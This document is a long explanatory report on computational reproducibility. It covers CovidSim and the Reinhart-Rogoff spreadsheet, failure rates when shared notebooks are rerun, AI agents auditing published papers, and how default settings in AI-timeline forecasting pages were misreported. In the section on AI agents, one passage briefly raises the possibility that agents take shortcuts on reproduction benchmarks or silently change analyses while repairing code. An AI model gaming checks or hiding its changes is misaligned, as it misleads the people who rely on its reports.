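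Three inputs explained about half of the variation in the stricter scenario and two-thirds in the looser one: the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the effect of social distancing on contacts, and the delay before sick people began to isolate. The last two describe how people respond to policy, which nobody could have measured in March 2020.

The ranges also missed the real epidemic. Britain's recorded deaths were clearly higher than forecast in the stricter scenario, and the looser scenario fitted better but still poorly. The team had kept the reproduction number and the intensive-care triggers fixed within each scenario. Estimating the triggers from data gave similar results, so they concluded that adjusting the triggers alone was not enough. Rice and colleagues found that a reproduction number of 3 to 3.5 would have matched the later deaths. Report 9 had not claimed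 to predict the number of deaths in the coming months. Its main message was that Britain would need several measures at once, and the new runs did not contradict this.

### Slips, hidden choices and wrong structure

A coding slip makes a program do something its author did not intend, like the formula that stopped at row 44. The author will usually concede it. A hidden choice is deliberate but missing from the published account, and people can still disagree about it once it is known, as they did about New Zealand. A model has the wrong structure when its equations leave out or misrepresent something important in the world, even if the program runs them correctly.

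| Problem | How it came to light | Time since publication |
|---|---|---|
| Five countries missing from the averages | Herndon and colleagues read the working spreadsheet | about three years |
| Excluded years and equal weight per country | the same spreadsheet | about three years |
| Different results from the same seeds | the Edinburgh team ran the public code | under two months |
| University closures missing from an input file | Rice and colleagues read the input files | under seven months |
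| Wide range of forecasts from uncertain inputs | thousands of runs on a supercomputer | eleven months |

The critique of Reinhart and Rogoff's paper took three years mostly because nobody had asked for the spreadsheet, and it appeared within two weeks of their sending the file. CovidSim's problems surfaced faster because the code was public and the forecast was at the centre of a political fight. However, the seed bug may well be older than Report 9, since the developers had introduced it during an earlier change without noticing.

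Neither release could settle whether the model described the world accurately. Even if every cell in the debt spreadsheet were correct and everyone agreed on the weights, the average would not show whether debt slows growth or slow growth drives up debt, since a recession cuts tax revenue and forces governments to borrow. Reinhart and Rogoff said in their *New York Times* essay that causation runs both ways. Herndon and colleagues adopted the 2010 paper's assumption that debt comes first because they were checking its arithmetic.

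A better fit to the death figures is only weak evidence about CovidSim's structure because, as Rice and colleagues point out, changes to other inputs could have matched the data as well as a higher reproduction number did. Some doubts about the structure could be raised without the code. In the model, people catch the virus at home, school, university or work, or in the wider community, but a large number of Britain's first-wave deaths were in care homes. An epidemiologist who had read only a description of the model could have asked how it handled care homes.

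## Why notebooks and analysis code often cannot be rerun

Stephen Eglen reran a version of CovidSim that professional programmers had just documented and reorganised. Most shared research code gets no such attention. Several teams have downloaded it in bulk and run it on clean machines, and in each of the tests described here, roughly three-quarters or more of the files stopped with an error.

### What happens when strangers run the code

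*A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks* (Pimentel, Murta and colleagues, 2019) is the largest and oldest test of whether notebooks can be rerun. The team collected 1.4 million notebooks from GitHub made with Jupyter, the most widely used notebook software. A Jupyter notebook is a series of cells containing text or code, and numbers beside the code cells show the order in which the author ran them. The team tried to rerun 863,878 Python notebooks in which those numbers gave a clear order, allowing five minutes for each. About 24% finished, and only 4% gave the results that the author had saved. Some of the failures matter little, since about a fifth of the collection contained words like "homework" or "lesson", which suggests coursework.

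Samuel and Mietchen (2024), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, studied only notebooks from GitHub repositories mentioned in biomedical articles. They found 27,271 notebooks, of which 22,578 used Python. They tried to set up 15,817 of these, then ran the 10,388 for which they could install the necessary software. Of the notebooks they ran, 1,203 finished and 879 gave results identical to the originals. Those 879 are 8.5% of the notebooks they ran but under 4% of all the Python notebooks they found, so a quoted success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which notebooks it counts.

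Many social scientists write their analyses in R, a statistical programming language. *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution* (Trisovic, Lau and colleagues, 2022) tested R files from the Harvard Dataverse, an archive where researchers deposit the data and code behind their papers. A file counted as a success if it ran under any of three versions of R. About a quarter of the files with a clear result ran. After a cleaning program made simple repairs, the share rose to 40% according to the paper's results table, or 44% according to its abstract. These figures exclude the half of the files that ran out of time, so the true rate could be quite different.

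Newer studies have found little improvement. Saju, Holtdirk and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Reproducibility of R Code Supplements on OSF*, tested projects from the Open Science Framework (OSF), a site where researchers share their work. Nguyen, Gill and Gulzar (2025), in *Are the Majority of Public Computational Notebooks Pathologically Non-Executable?*, chose notebooks from GitHub repositories with at least four stars because they expected people to reuse them.

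| Study | What the team ran | Finished without error | Same results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pimentel and colleagues | 863,878 notebooks from GitHub | 24% | 4% |
| Samuel and Mietchen | 10,388 biomedical notebooks | 12% | 8.5% |
| Trisovic and colleagues | 3,830 R files with a clear result | 25% | not measured |
| Saju and colleagues | 460 R scripts | 26% | not measured |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 42,546 popular notebooks | 18.5% | not measured |

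These rates come from running the code automatically, without changes. People do much better because they can correct a file name or work out which script to run first. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Gay, Miske and colleagues sampled 600 papers published between 2009 and 2018. They checked the 143 for which they had data, and reproduced 54% precisely and 74% at least approximately. These figures rose to 77% and 91% for papers with both data and code shared, according to Karolinska Institutet (2026). But data were available for only 24% of the sampled papers.

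### Where the code breaks

**Libraries.** Nearly all analysis code uses libraries, which are packages of code that other people wrote and keep updating. A missing library stopped 55% of the notebooks that Nguyen and colleagues ran. Authors can include a file listing the libraries, but Pimentel and colleagues could not install the listed libraries for 63% of the notebooks that had such a file, often because the file was malformed or pointed to something no longer online. Missing libraries stopped a larger share of notebooks with a list (45%) than without one (31%). For notebooks without a list, the team had installed a standard bundle of more than 100 scientific packages, which was more useful than an incomplete list.

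A changed library can do more harm than a missing one, because the code may still run but give a different answer. In Samuel and Mietchen's study, 324 notebooks finished with results that differed from the originals. Only one of them came with a list of libraries, whereas many of the notebooks with identical results did. A forecast published as a notebook, as Cotra's was in 2020, can start giving different results as libraries change, even if nobody edits it.

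**Data.** *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality* (2026) reports on 19 notebooks that researchers tested by hand. Only two were fully reproducible, and missing data files caused 11 of the 15 clear failures. Authors sometimes leave data out because it is private or too large to post. In many of the 11 cases, the code had a placeholder instead of the file's location, with no instructions for getting the file.

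**Cell order.** A notebook's author can run cells in any order and any number of times, and the results stay in the computer's memory. If a cell adds two years to a forecast and the author runs it twice, the saved forecast will be four years later, but a reader who runs each cell once will get a forecast only two years later. Authors also delete cells whose results are still in memory, so the notebook works for them but fails for everyone else. Nguyen and colleagues describe a tutorial that refers to a function missing from the notebook, although the saved output shows that the function once worked.

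Errors of this type stopped about 15% of the notebooks in Pimentel and colleagues' study but under 1% in Nguyen and colleagues' sample of popular ones, probably because authors tidy up notebooks they expect others to use. Pimentel and colleagues reran the cells in the order the authors had run them. In a follow-up they also tried other orders, which raised the share of notebooks with matching results from 4.90% to 15.04%, according to *Similarity-Based Assessment of Computational Reproducibility in Jupyter Notebooks* (2025).

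Code can fail on another computer because it uses absolute file paths. An absolute path gives a file's full location on one computer, often starting with the author's user folder, which other computers don't have. A relative path starts from the folder containing the code, so it works wherever someone copies the project. Invalid paths caused 19% of the failures in Saju and colleagues' study, second only to missing packages at 26%. They are easy to repair. Trisovic and colleagues' cleaning program fixed every error that came from the R command for choosing a working folder.

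A Monte Carlo simulation without a fixed seed gives a slightly different forecast each time it runs. A reader who reruns it gets no error message and cannot tell whether the difference from the published forecast matters.

**Hosted services.** Some code depends on a website or AI system run by another organisation, which can change or close it at any time. The Chinese news article *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) covers an audit of papers from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Four of the papers relied on AI systems that had since gone offline, so nobody can repeat those experiments. Live data causes a milder problem. A forecasting model that downloads the latest benchmark scores will change its forecast whenever the scores change, and one that reads the date from the computer's clock, as the *AI 2027* code seemed to do, can give different results from one day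 to the next.

### What each remedy fixes

The first step is pinning versions, which means listing every library with the exact version used so that a later update doesn't change the result. This works only as long as the old versions remain available, and package archives sometimes remove them for security or licensing reasons.

A data snapshot is a dated copy of every input, stored with the code. It prevents missing files and keeps a fixed version of anything the code would otherwise download. If the analysis depends on an AI system's answers, saving them means readers can rerun it after the service has closed. OSF lets researchers freeze a time-stamped copy of a project, but only 58 of the 296 projects in Saju and colleagues' sample had one, and nine of those copies lacked scripts the team needed. For 32 projects, scripts had disappeared from their original location.

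Before publishing a notebook, its author should also restart it, which clears its variables from memory, and run every cell once from top to bottom. This exposes code that depends on deleted cells and cells that are in the wrong order. Doing it on a different computer also catches absolute paths and unlisted libraries, and takes little more time than the run itself.

A fixed seed helps find mistakes, since any remaining difference between two runs must come from something else. It can fail if the software changes how it uses the random numbers, as CovidSim did.

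An author can preserve the rest of the computer's set-up by publishing a container, which packages the code with its libraries and system software. The team that reran CovidSim's original code found that differences between machines can matter a great deal.

Samuel, Mietchen and colleagues (2026), in *Containing the Reproducibility Gap*, automatically built containers for 443 biomedical notebooks by reading which libraries the code imports. This resolved two-thirds of the earlier library failures, but 54% of the notebooks still matched their original output poorly, mostly because of other errors and random variation. Because the team was working years after publication, it had to guess each notebook's set-up, which authors can avoid by building the container when they publish.

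Automated tests, which CovidSim lacked, help authors notice changes they made by accident. Trisovic and colleagues found no R testing libraries in the packages they studied, and only about 1.5% of notebooks have tests. Tests can also check whether a result makes sense, as running the *AI 2027* code backwards would have done.

Some tests of shared code can be run without knowing the subject. Metacheck, described by its co-developer in *Automatic computational reproducibility checks with Metacheck* (Lakens, 2026), uses fixed rules to look for absolute paths, libraries the code never loads, files missing from the repository, and reported numbers that the code does not compute.

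The last remedy is to state a tolerance, which is how far a rerun may differ from the original and still count as a match. Gay and colleagues counted a result as approximately reproduced if it was within 15% of the original effect or within 0.05 of the original P value, a measure of statistical significance. For a Monte Carlo simulation, the author can calculate how much of the tolerance is needed to allow for chance differences between runs.

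### How much two reruns can differ by chance

Suppose a model gives a 25% probability that coding will be fully automated by some date, because that happened in a quarter of its simulated futures. If *p* is the probability and *n* the number of independent runs, the 95% sampling interval is about

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For 1,000 runs, the square root is 0.0137, so the interval is about ±2.7 percentage points. With 10,000 runs, it is about ±0.85 points, only about three times narrower, because the width shrinks with the square root of the number of runs.

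Two reruns can differ by more than this because both contain random error, so the interval for their difference is √2 times as wide.

| Number of runs | One estimate of 25% | Difference between two reruns |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | ±4.2 points | ±6.0 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.7 points | ±3.8 points |
| 10,000 | ±0.85 points | ±1.2 points |
| 100,000 | ±0.27 points | ±0.38 points |

If an author publishes 25% and a reader's rerun gives 28%, the difference could easily be chance when each used 1,000 simulation runs. With 10,000 runs each, a changed library, a different input or a bug is a more likely cause.

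Filtering runs, as the AI Futures Project did in November 2026, increases the sampling error. If a forecaster starts with 10,000 runs and 4% match, 400 remain, and a 25% probability calculated from those is uncertain by more than four percentage points. Anyone publishing a filtered forecast should therefore say how many runs remained.

Fixing the seed hides this sampling error but doesn't reduce it. If an unlucky seed gives 28% where a million runs would give 25%, every reader who uses that seed will get exactly 28%. Running the model with several seeds shows how much the result varies by chance, and so whether its last digit is reliable. More runs or seeds won't correct a bad guess in the inputs, which is usually the larger problem in forecasts about AI.

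### What AI agents can check

Checking papers by hand takes a lot of work. *Reproducibility and Robustness of Economics and Political Science Research* (Brodeur et al., 2026), a study that reproduced 110 articles, has 376 authors. An AI agent, an AI system that can run commands and edit files by itself, could do much of this checking.

In 2024 and 2025, AI agents were poor at reproducing studies and at judging whether studies were reproducible. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) uses 90 papers to test whether an agent can reproduce a study's results from its code and data. In *REPRO-Bench* (2025), an agent reads a social science paper and its files and scores how reproducible the paper is on a four-point scale. The best existing agent gave the right score for 21.4% of the 112 papers, worse than the 25% expected from random guessing. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative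 Social Science* (2026) describes a 2025 trial that compared teams of people without AI, teams of people with AI help and teams led by AI. The AI-led teams did worse.

Agents then improved quickly. On the hardest version of CORE-Bench, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Claude Code* page lists scores of 47% for Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, and 78% for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. The automatic grader had marked some of Opus 4.5's correct answers wrong, and manual correction raised its score to 95%. Kapoor (2025) declared the benchmark solved in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The software around the AI system also mattered, since Opus 4.5 did far worse with the benchmark's own agent program.

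By late 2026, researchers could audit whole journals. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran an AI system on 4,452 replication packages from five economics journals. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices (78%), but that count doesn't distinguish a harmless mismatch from one that overturns a conclusion. In 496 articles, the system also made a calculation more than ten times as fast, with similar or better accuracy. A forecaster whose simulation runs ten times as fast can do ten times as many runs in the same time, which cuts sampling error by about two-thirds.

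Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, sampled 100 papers from a leading machine learning conference and found code for 87. Their agent compared each paper's claims with the code and raised 609 discrepancies. Eleven researchers reviewed 120 of these and judged 1.7% wrong and another 8.3% trivial. Most of the discrepancies were missing code or mismatches between the code and its description, like those titotal found by reading the code for the *AI 2027* forecast. In only 8% of the papers, the agent could locate the code behind every result it traced.

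The ICML audit had similar results. It covered 92 papers with at least five checkable claims each, and the agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in only 34 of them. One paper's main claimed advantage was that its method trained only 0.77% of an AI system's parameters, but the version its authors released had trained 6.31%. 程 warns that a failed reproduction is not evidence of fraud. The agents may also have caused some of the failures themselves.

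In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested what share of known errors AI systems detect in policy evaluation papers. The share rose from about 30% with the first reasoning systems to 99% with Codex 5.6 Sol in July 2026. The 99% applies to test cases with one error each, and Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had not yet run all the newest systems on cases with two. They measured false alarms with an earlier system, so the 99% doesn't show how many of Codex 5.6 Sol's warnings are correct.

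Nadgir and colleagues (2026) argue in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* that high accuracy on CORE-Bench is weak evidence that agents avoid shortcuts, work reliably or can handle unfamiliar problems. An agent that repairs broken code can also change the analysis. When Nguyen and colleagues used an AI system to invent missing data files, more notebooks ran, but the results were unrelated to the original data. They accepted this because they were testing only whether the code would run. Someone checking a forecast needs a list of every change the agent made.

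Agents can sometimes reproduce results without the original code. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could reproduce social science results from the data and a description of the methods. An agent could rebuild GATE from its equations, but it would have to choose between the two published values for the returns to hardware research.

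## How default settings become the accepted answer

In January 2026, newspapers reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast for superintelligence. Several took the new date from the opening page of the AI Futures Model's website, which by default used the parameters of Eli Lifland, who expected events to take years longer than Kokotajlo did. AI Futures Project lists the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror as papers that presented the page's result as Kokotajlo's view.

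The four papers also compared the new date with the wrong old one. In *AI 2027*, 2027 was the authors' mode, or most likely year, and their medians were later because the forecasts had a long tail of late dates. The table lists the figures in circulation, with AGI defined as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Figure | Whose | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
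| 2027 | The scenario's authors, April 2025 | Most likely year |
| 2028 | Kokotajlo, April 2025 | Median for AGI |
| 2031 | Lifland, April 2025 | Median for AGI |
| December 2030 | Kokotajlo, January 2026 | Median for AGI |
| January 2035 | Lifland, January 2026 | Median for AGI |
| 2034 | The website's opening page, January 2026 | Superintelligence, in one run at Lifland's median parameters |

The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* gives 2034 as the group's revised prediction for superintelligence and describes the delay as about three years. That length is close to correct, since Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years since April 2025 and Lifland's by about three and a half. But 2027 and 2034 are seven years apart, and the two dates refer to different things.

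The 2034 date was not Lifland's view either. His median for AGI was a year and a half earlier than the model's output with his parameters, which implies an output of about mid-2036. Yet the page dated superintelligence, a more advanced milestone, to 2034. Most likely, the page showed a single run with every parameter at its median, while the 2036 figure was the median of many runs.

### Why the label did not help

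The page had a note at the top left explaining that the dates came from Lifland's parameters. Kokotajlo and colleagues had also added a notice to the front page of *AI 2027* on 22 November, more than a month before the stories appeared, distinguishing their modal year from their medians.

Reporters covering the changed forecast needed an old date and a new one, and neither label gave them the right number. The two easiest dates to find were 2027 and 2034. The AI Futures Project concedes that it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently. The Independent quoted Kokotajlo as saying that the group's timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published", but still measured the delay from 2027. People also drop the label when they copy a date into a headline. Kokotajlo was the best-known member of the group and had just posted about the revision, so readers would naturally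 take any date from its website as his.

TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) likewise presented the whole revision as one man changing his prediction, though it put 2030 under its headline.

The authors responded by loading Kokotajlo's parameters first. This was sensible because it brought the page closer to what readers already assumed, but the model's output was still not his all-things-considered forecast.

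### Defaults that outlive their inputs

Even a correctly attributed default goes out of date. Later users of the Full Takeoff Model usually give its original date for full automation as 2040, although Tom Davidson's report gives 2043 or 2044, depending on the statistic. In 2025 a forecaster updated two of the model's inputs, separately and then together, and the same equations gave dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

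| Change to the original settings | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Effective compute grows 12-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold | late 2034 |
| Training requirement falls from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Only the default growth rate is clearly out of date. Epoch AI measured the growth rate after Davidson chose his settings, and each year the default falls behind by another factor of 12/2.5, or about 4.8. The lower training requirement depends on a new judgement that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Someone who put the figure at 1% would get a higher requirement.

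When Epoch AI launched the playground, it said it was actively developing the model. The newer growth figures appeared elsewhere on its website, and few visitors probably converted them into the playground's settings.

Ajeya Cotra's median year for transformative AI shows how a number can persist after its author has changed it. In August 2022 she moved it from 2050 to 2040. *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) announced the change on the Effective Altruism Forum. A commenter asked for the title to include the word "median" and the 15% chance by 2030, so readers wouldn't conclude that the world was safe until 2040.

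Later writers have reported the revision inconsistently. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes both medians and the years by which Cotra gave a 15% chance, 2036 in the original forecast and 2030 in the revision. Sarma and colleagues also give both dates, but they attribute the change to faster progress in algorithms and scaling, whereas Cotra's main reason was that she had lowered the bar for what counted as transformative. Astral Codex Ten mentions the revision but uses 2053 as the starting date when it compares her forecast with Davidson's. At least one short history of AI forecasting from late 2025 gives only 2050.

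Whether 2050 is out of date also depends on the definition of transformative AI, which people who repeat the date tend to leave out along with the revision. One forum commenter, using the definition in Cotra's original report (tenfold faster growth), still considered a median of around 2050 reasonable and put their own at about 2045.

Karnofsky defended Cotra's report as a way of bounding AI timelines, but most people quoted its midpoint and left out the range. The median was 2090 with her conservative inputs and 2040 with her aggressive ones. Within two years, her personal median had moved to the aggressive end of that range.

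New models can also reuse old defaults, as the Full Takeoff Model and GATE did with Cotra's training requirement. Two and a half years before GATE came out, Cotra had written that a noticeably smaller AI system might be enough. *GATE* calls the parameter highly uncertain and allows values from 10³³ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, but that range also comes from Cotra. If all three models predict full automation later than it arrives, one judgement from 2020 could be much of the reason.

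Adjustable inputs did not prevent this, even though, as Astral Codex Ten points out, Cotra gave readers widgets and told them which parameters mattered most. People who did change the inputs could get very different answers. One reader recalled replacing each value in Cotra's spreadsheet with a preferred one and getting a median of about 2030. Another questioned what the method added if the same file could produce either 2030 or 2050. That is a fair challenge, and it also shows how much the famous date depended on the file's settings.

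### What experiments have found about defaults

Most research on defaults concerns choices in which a person who does nothing gets the preselected option. The standard meta-analysis is *When and why defaults influence decisions*, by Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019). It pools 58 studies with 73,675 participants and finds an average effect of *d* = 0.68, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 0.83. The unit *d* is a difference in standard deviations. For a yes-or-no choice that half of people would make without a default, a common conversion gives the share who make it when it is the default:

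share = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.81*d*))

An effect of 0.68 raises the share of people who choose the default from 50% to about 77%. Results varied a lot between studies. Several found no significant effect, and in two, people moved away from the default.

Averages like this are probably too high, because journals are less likely to publish studies that find nothing. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 200 studies of nudges, which include defaults, reminders and redesigned forms, and found an average effect of about 0.43. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) corrected the same data for this bias, and the average fell to 0.04. By the formula above, an effect of 0.04 would move a 50% share to 52%. This doesn't show that defaults have no effect, because the correction covers nudges of every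 kind and their effects differ widely, but it does make 0.68 a poor guide to what a new default will do.

Some individual defaults have large effects. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Madrian and Shea studied an American company that began automatically enrolling new employees in its pension plan. Participation was 86% among those employees, compared with 49% among people hired shortly before the change. Many of the new members also kept the company's default contribution rate and investment fund, although both were quite cautious.

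Researchers usually propose three reasons why people keep defaults. People may take the default as a recommendation, avoid the effort of changing it, or treat it as the reference point, so that any departure feels like a loss. Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults had larger effects when they operated through implied recommendation or the reference point, but they did not find the same for effort. Madrian and Shea thought that employees kept the default both from inertia and because they believed the company was giving investment advice.

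Related research is on anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they saw beforehand. In the best-known experiment, from 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel that stopped at either 10 or 65 and then asked people what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Anchoring has replicated much better than most findings of its kind. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein et al., 2014) repeated four anchoring tests with 36 groups of participants and found large effects in all four.

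### From pension plans to simulators

A new employee who ignores the pension form has still made a financial decision, but a visitor who ignores the sliders on a forecasting page leaves with a date in mind without having decided anything. The high enrolment figures therefore measure decisions made by inaction, which have no counterpart on a forecasting page, so there is no reason to expect a 37-point effect from changing the parameter set.

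Implied recommendation probably carries over best, because the defaults in a simulator are usually the values its author believes. In January 2026 the newspapers correctly inferred that someone at the AI Futures Project endorsed the settings, but they named the wrong person. Effort may matter more in a simulator than it did in the meta-analysis. Changing a pension rate means filling in one box, while the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters by METR's count, and setting most of them takes some knowledge of AI research.

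Anchoring is the closer parallel, because a forecast is an estimate and not a purchase or an enrolment. But the number on Tversky and Kahneman's wheel was random, so any movement towards it was an error. The date on a forecaster's page contains information, so a reader who knows little about AI should move towards it. To show that the page had misled readers, an experiment would have to show that they moved further than the evidence justified, or that they moved because of a date whose basis they had misunderstood. Finding that they gave later dates after seeing 2034 than after seeing 2030 would not be enough.

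### The climate scenario that became business as usual

A larger example comes from climate research, where modellers published four standard pathways for greenhouse gases in 2011, named after the extra heating each would cause by 2100. The highest, RCP8.5, stood for 8.5 watts per square metre. Researchers used it heavily, partly because a strong signal is easier to detect in a simulation, and many papers and news stories called it "business as usual". But in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2014 synthesis, RCP8.5 was the top of the range for futures without additional climate policy, which started at RCP6.0.

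Hausfather and Peters (2020) criticized the use of "business as usual" for RCP8.5 in a *Nature* commentary titled *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*. They argued that RCP8.5 was meant to explore an unlikely, high-risk future. It required a roughly fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century and resulted in nearly 5°C of warming, while existing policies were projected to lead to about 3°C. In their view, presenting the worst case as the expected one distorts estimates of the value of climate policy and can encourage defeatism.

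Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) defended the scenario in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They calculated that total emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of the RCP8.5 path, and that RCP8.5 was still the best match to mid-century totals projected under current and stated policies. They considered the scenario useful for assessing risk over the next few decades because cumulative emissions largely determine warming. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match depended on land-use emissions, which are hard to measure, and that fossil fuel emissions were already falling below the path.

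The defence is strongest for studies that end around 2050, and it gives little support to the label. A path can fit fifteen years of totals and still be unlikely to describe 2100, because conditions then depend on how much coal people burn after 2050. The high scenario is still useful for showing how bad things could get, provided people present it that way.

RCP8.5 became the default climate scenario even though no web page loaded it first. The modellers published a set of four futures, as critics of single forecasts recommend, and did not name a favourite. But many researchers chose RCP8.5, and readers then took the most common choice for the most likely one.

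### Remedies and what they cost

A page that runs a model has to load some numbers, and carefully chosen defaults help readers. METR found that a single parameter, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon gets harder or easier, could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Few visitors have an opinion about that parameter. Somebody who has studied it for months can supply a reasonable value, leaving visitors to change the things they do know about. In 2023 Kokotajlo similarly advised users of the Full Takeoff Model to go through the five or ten most important variables, change the ones they disagreed with and leave the others alone. This argument is sound as long as readers know who chose the defaults and when. Readers in January 2026 were mistaken about who had chosen them, and users of the Full Takeoff Model in 2025 were relying on outdated figures.

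Showing several named parameter sets side by side would probably have prevented the January mistake, since there would have been no single date to copy. The AI Futures Project's home page now shows team members' probabilities for the full automation of software engineering together. But readers can mistake the views of colleagues who share a model and most of their evidence for a cross-section of expert opinion. Including outsiders' inputs gives a much wider range. For the biological anchors, a page with inputs from Marius Hobbhahn, Cotra and the superforecasters would show medians of 2036, about 2050 and about 2090. Somebody also has to keep every set up to date, and a reporter can still choose the most famous name or the most alarming date.

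Showing a range by default instead of a single value would at least let readers see that the author is unsure. But people may still quote a single value. Cotra published a range of 2040 to 2090 and people quoted 2050, while climate modellers published four pathways and people quoted the highest. A range also doesn't show which values are most likely unless the page adds a median, which readers will then copy.

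Asking readers to estimate a date before showing them the author's gives them a reference point of their own. In experiments on advice, Harvey and Fischer (1997) found that people who had already made an estimate moved only about 20–30% of the way towards an adviser's. This resistance helps well-informed readers when the default is bad, but hurts badly informed readers when the default is good. Asking first also adds a step when visitors are most likely to leave, and requires them to date a milestone they may have only just heard of.

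The AI Futures Project's record in 2026 shows how hard it would be to choose an expiry date for default settings. In April, the project said it was tentatively planning quarterly updates. The next came on 16 August, late because the team had been finishing its scenario *AI 2040*, as Lifland and colleagues explain. A three-month limit would have left the page without a valid default for about six weeks. The August forecasts would still have been valid 86 days later, on 10 November, when Lifland and colleagues replaced them because of METR's findings at Anthropic. A better rule would tie the expiry to evidence. For example, Davidson's settings could have carried a note saying that they assumed effective compute grew about 2.5-fold a year, and that anyone who saw a much higher measurement should stop using them. This takes more work than setting a date, because somebody has to check the measurements.

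A model with no default settings forces readers to think about each value, and for some decisions that works well. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) studied a company that required new employees to state whether they wanted to join its pension plan. Enrolment was 28 percentage points higher than when employees had to take the initiative. The paper concluded that forcing a choice makes most sense when people's needs differ greatly and they tend to procrastinate. Opinions about AI do differ, but the company could insist on an answer, whereas a visitor facing 33 empty boxes can close the page. Those who stayed would mostly be people who already had a view, so the blank form would not help the people who most needed it.

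The page could have prevented much of the January confusion more simply by printing the forecaster, statistic and date on the same line as the result, for example "Kokotajlo's median, August 2026: November 2027". Anyone who copied the line would then copy the label too, unless they deliberately removed it.

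## What readers learn from interactive models

When a page prints the forecaster's name beside the date, readers know whose view it is. People who build playgrounds hope readers will also understand the reasons behind the forecast by changing the inputs and seeing what happens to the results. Researchers have tested parts of this hope, mostly with charts, news articles and climate models.

### Explorable explanations

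The designer Bret Victor called such pages "explorable explanations" in his essay of the same name (Victor, 2011). His main example is a California ballot measure that would have charged car owners $18 a year to fund state parks. In his version of the official analysis, readers can drag the $18 to another amount, and the sentences below it update to show the resulting budget and number of visitors. Victor assumed that officials had a spreadsheet that did the same sums, but he did not consider a spreadsheet an explanation because no author guides the reader through it. He made the same complaint about "figure it out for yourself" interactive widgets. He thought the text should also make sense to readers who don't change anything.

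Nicky Case's simulations are among the best-known pages in this style. In *Parable of the Polygons*, which Case made with Vi Hart, readers first move shapes around a board by hand, following a rule about neighbours. The page then runs the same rule automatically and shows that slight individual biases can produce a segregated society. *Authoring and Publishing Interactive Articles* (Conlen, 2021) discusses this page in a review of sixty interactive articles, which Conlen wrote with Fred Hohman and others. The review links the pages' techniques to research on learning, such as the finding that people understand material better when they explain it to themselves. Conlen also notes that publishers seldom check whether the interactive parts of their articles work.

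In a 2024 postscript, Victor complained that people now use his term for almost any article with interactive pictures. He had meant an argument whose assumptions and calculations readers can see and edit, so that someone who disagrees can reply by changing the model. AI playgrounds are closer to this than most teaching pages because they support a disputed claim. They still fall short when the code is private, as with GATE, or when the disputed assumption has no slider.

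### How many readers touch the controls

Conlen recorded what visitors did on three interactive articles, which together drew more than 70,000 visits. The table covers readers on desktop computers.

| Subject of the article | Visits | Common behaviour | Rarer behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musical rhythm | 4,456 | 85% played a rhythm | 54% used the links in the text that played one |
| Simplifying complex data | 3,170 | 76% reached the end | about 45% clicked the buttons comparing methods, and the median reader never moved the slider |
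| Tuning a guitar | 27,603 | the median reader plucked a string 22 times | 23% tuned all six strings, and 2% adjusted the advanced sound example |

The 85% is probably too high, because moving the mouse across the rhythm diagram started the sound. The slider is the element here that most resembles a control on a forecasting page. Most people who used it dragged it to the far end, and only about 5% of readers went back and forth between moving it and examining the data. Forecasters should therefore expect visitors to try a slider's extreme values, where a model is most likely to give unreliable results. GATE's documentation warned of this problem in some parameter ranges.

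Newsrooms have found even less interest. Gregor Aisch, who made graphics for the New York Times, writes in *In Defense of Interactive Graphics* that he counted clicks on a prominent button in a couple of graphics and found that 85% of readers had not clicked. Those readers may well have read the graphics, but a claim spread online that 85% of Times readers ignored interactive graphics. The Mario Blog's *Interactive graphics* (2016) reports a talk by his colleague Archie Tse on why the paper was making fewer interactive pieces. Tse said that "readers just want to scroll" and told designers to assume that nobody would see anything hidden behind a mouse movement.

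Aisch instead concluded from the same numbers that designers should put everything essential in plain view and keep the interaction for the readers who want it, because those readers can catch errors. When the newspaper let people hover over a chart of European election results to see party names and vote shares, they found so many errors that the graphic needed a record number of corrections.

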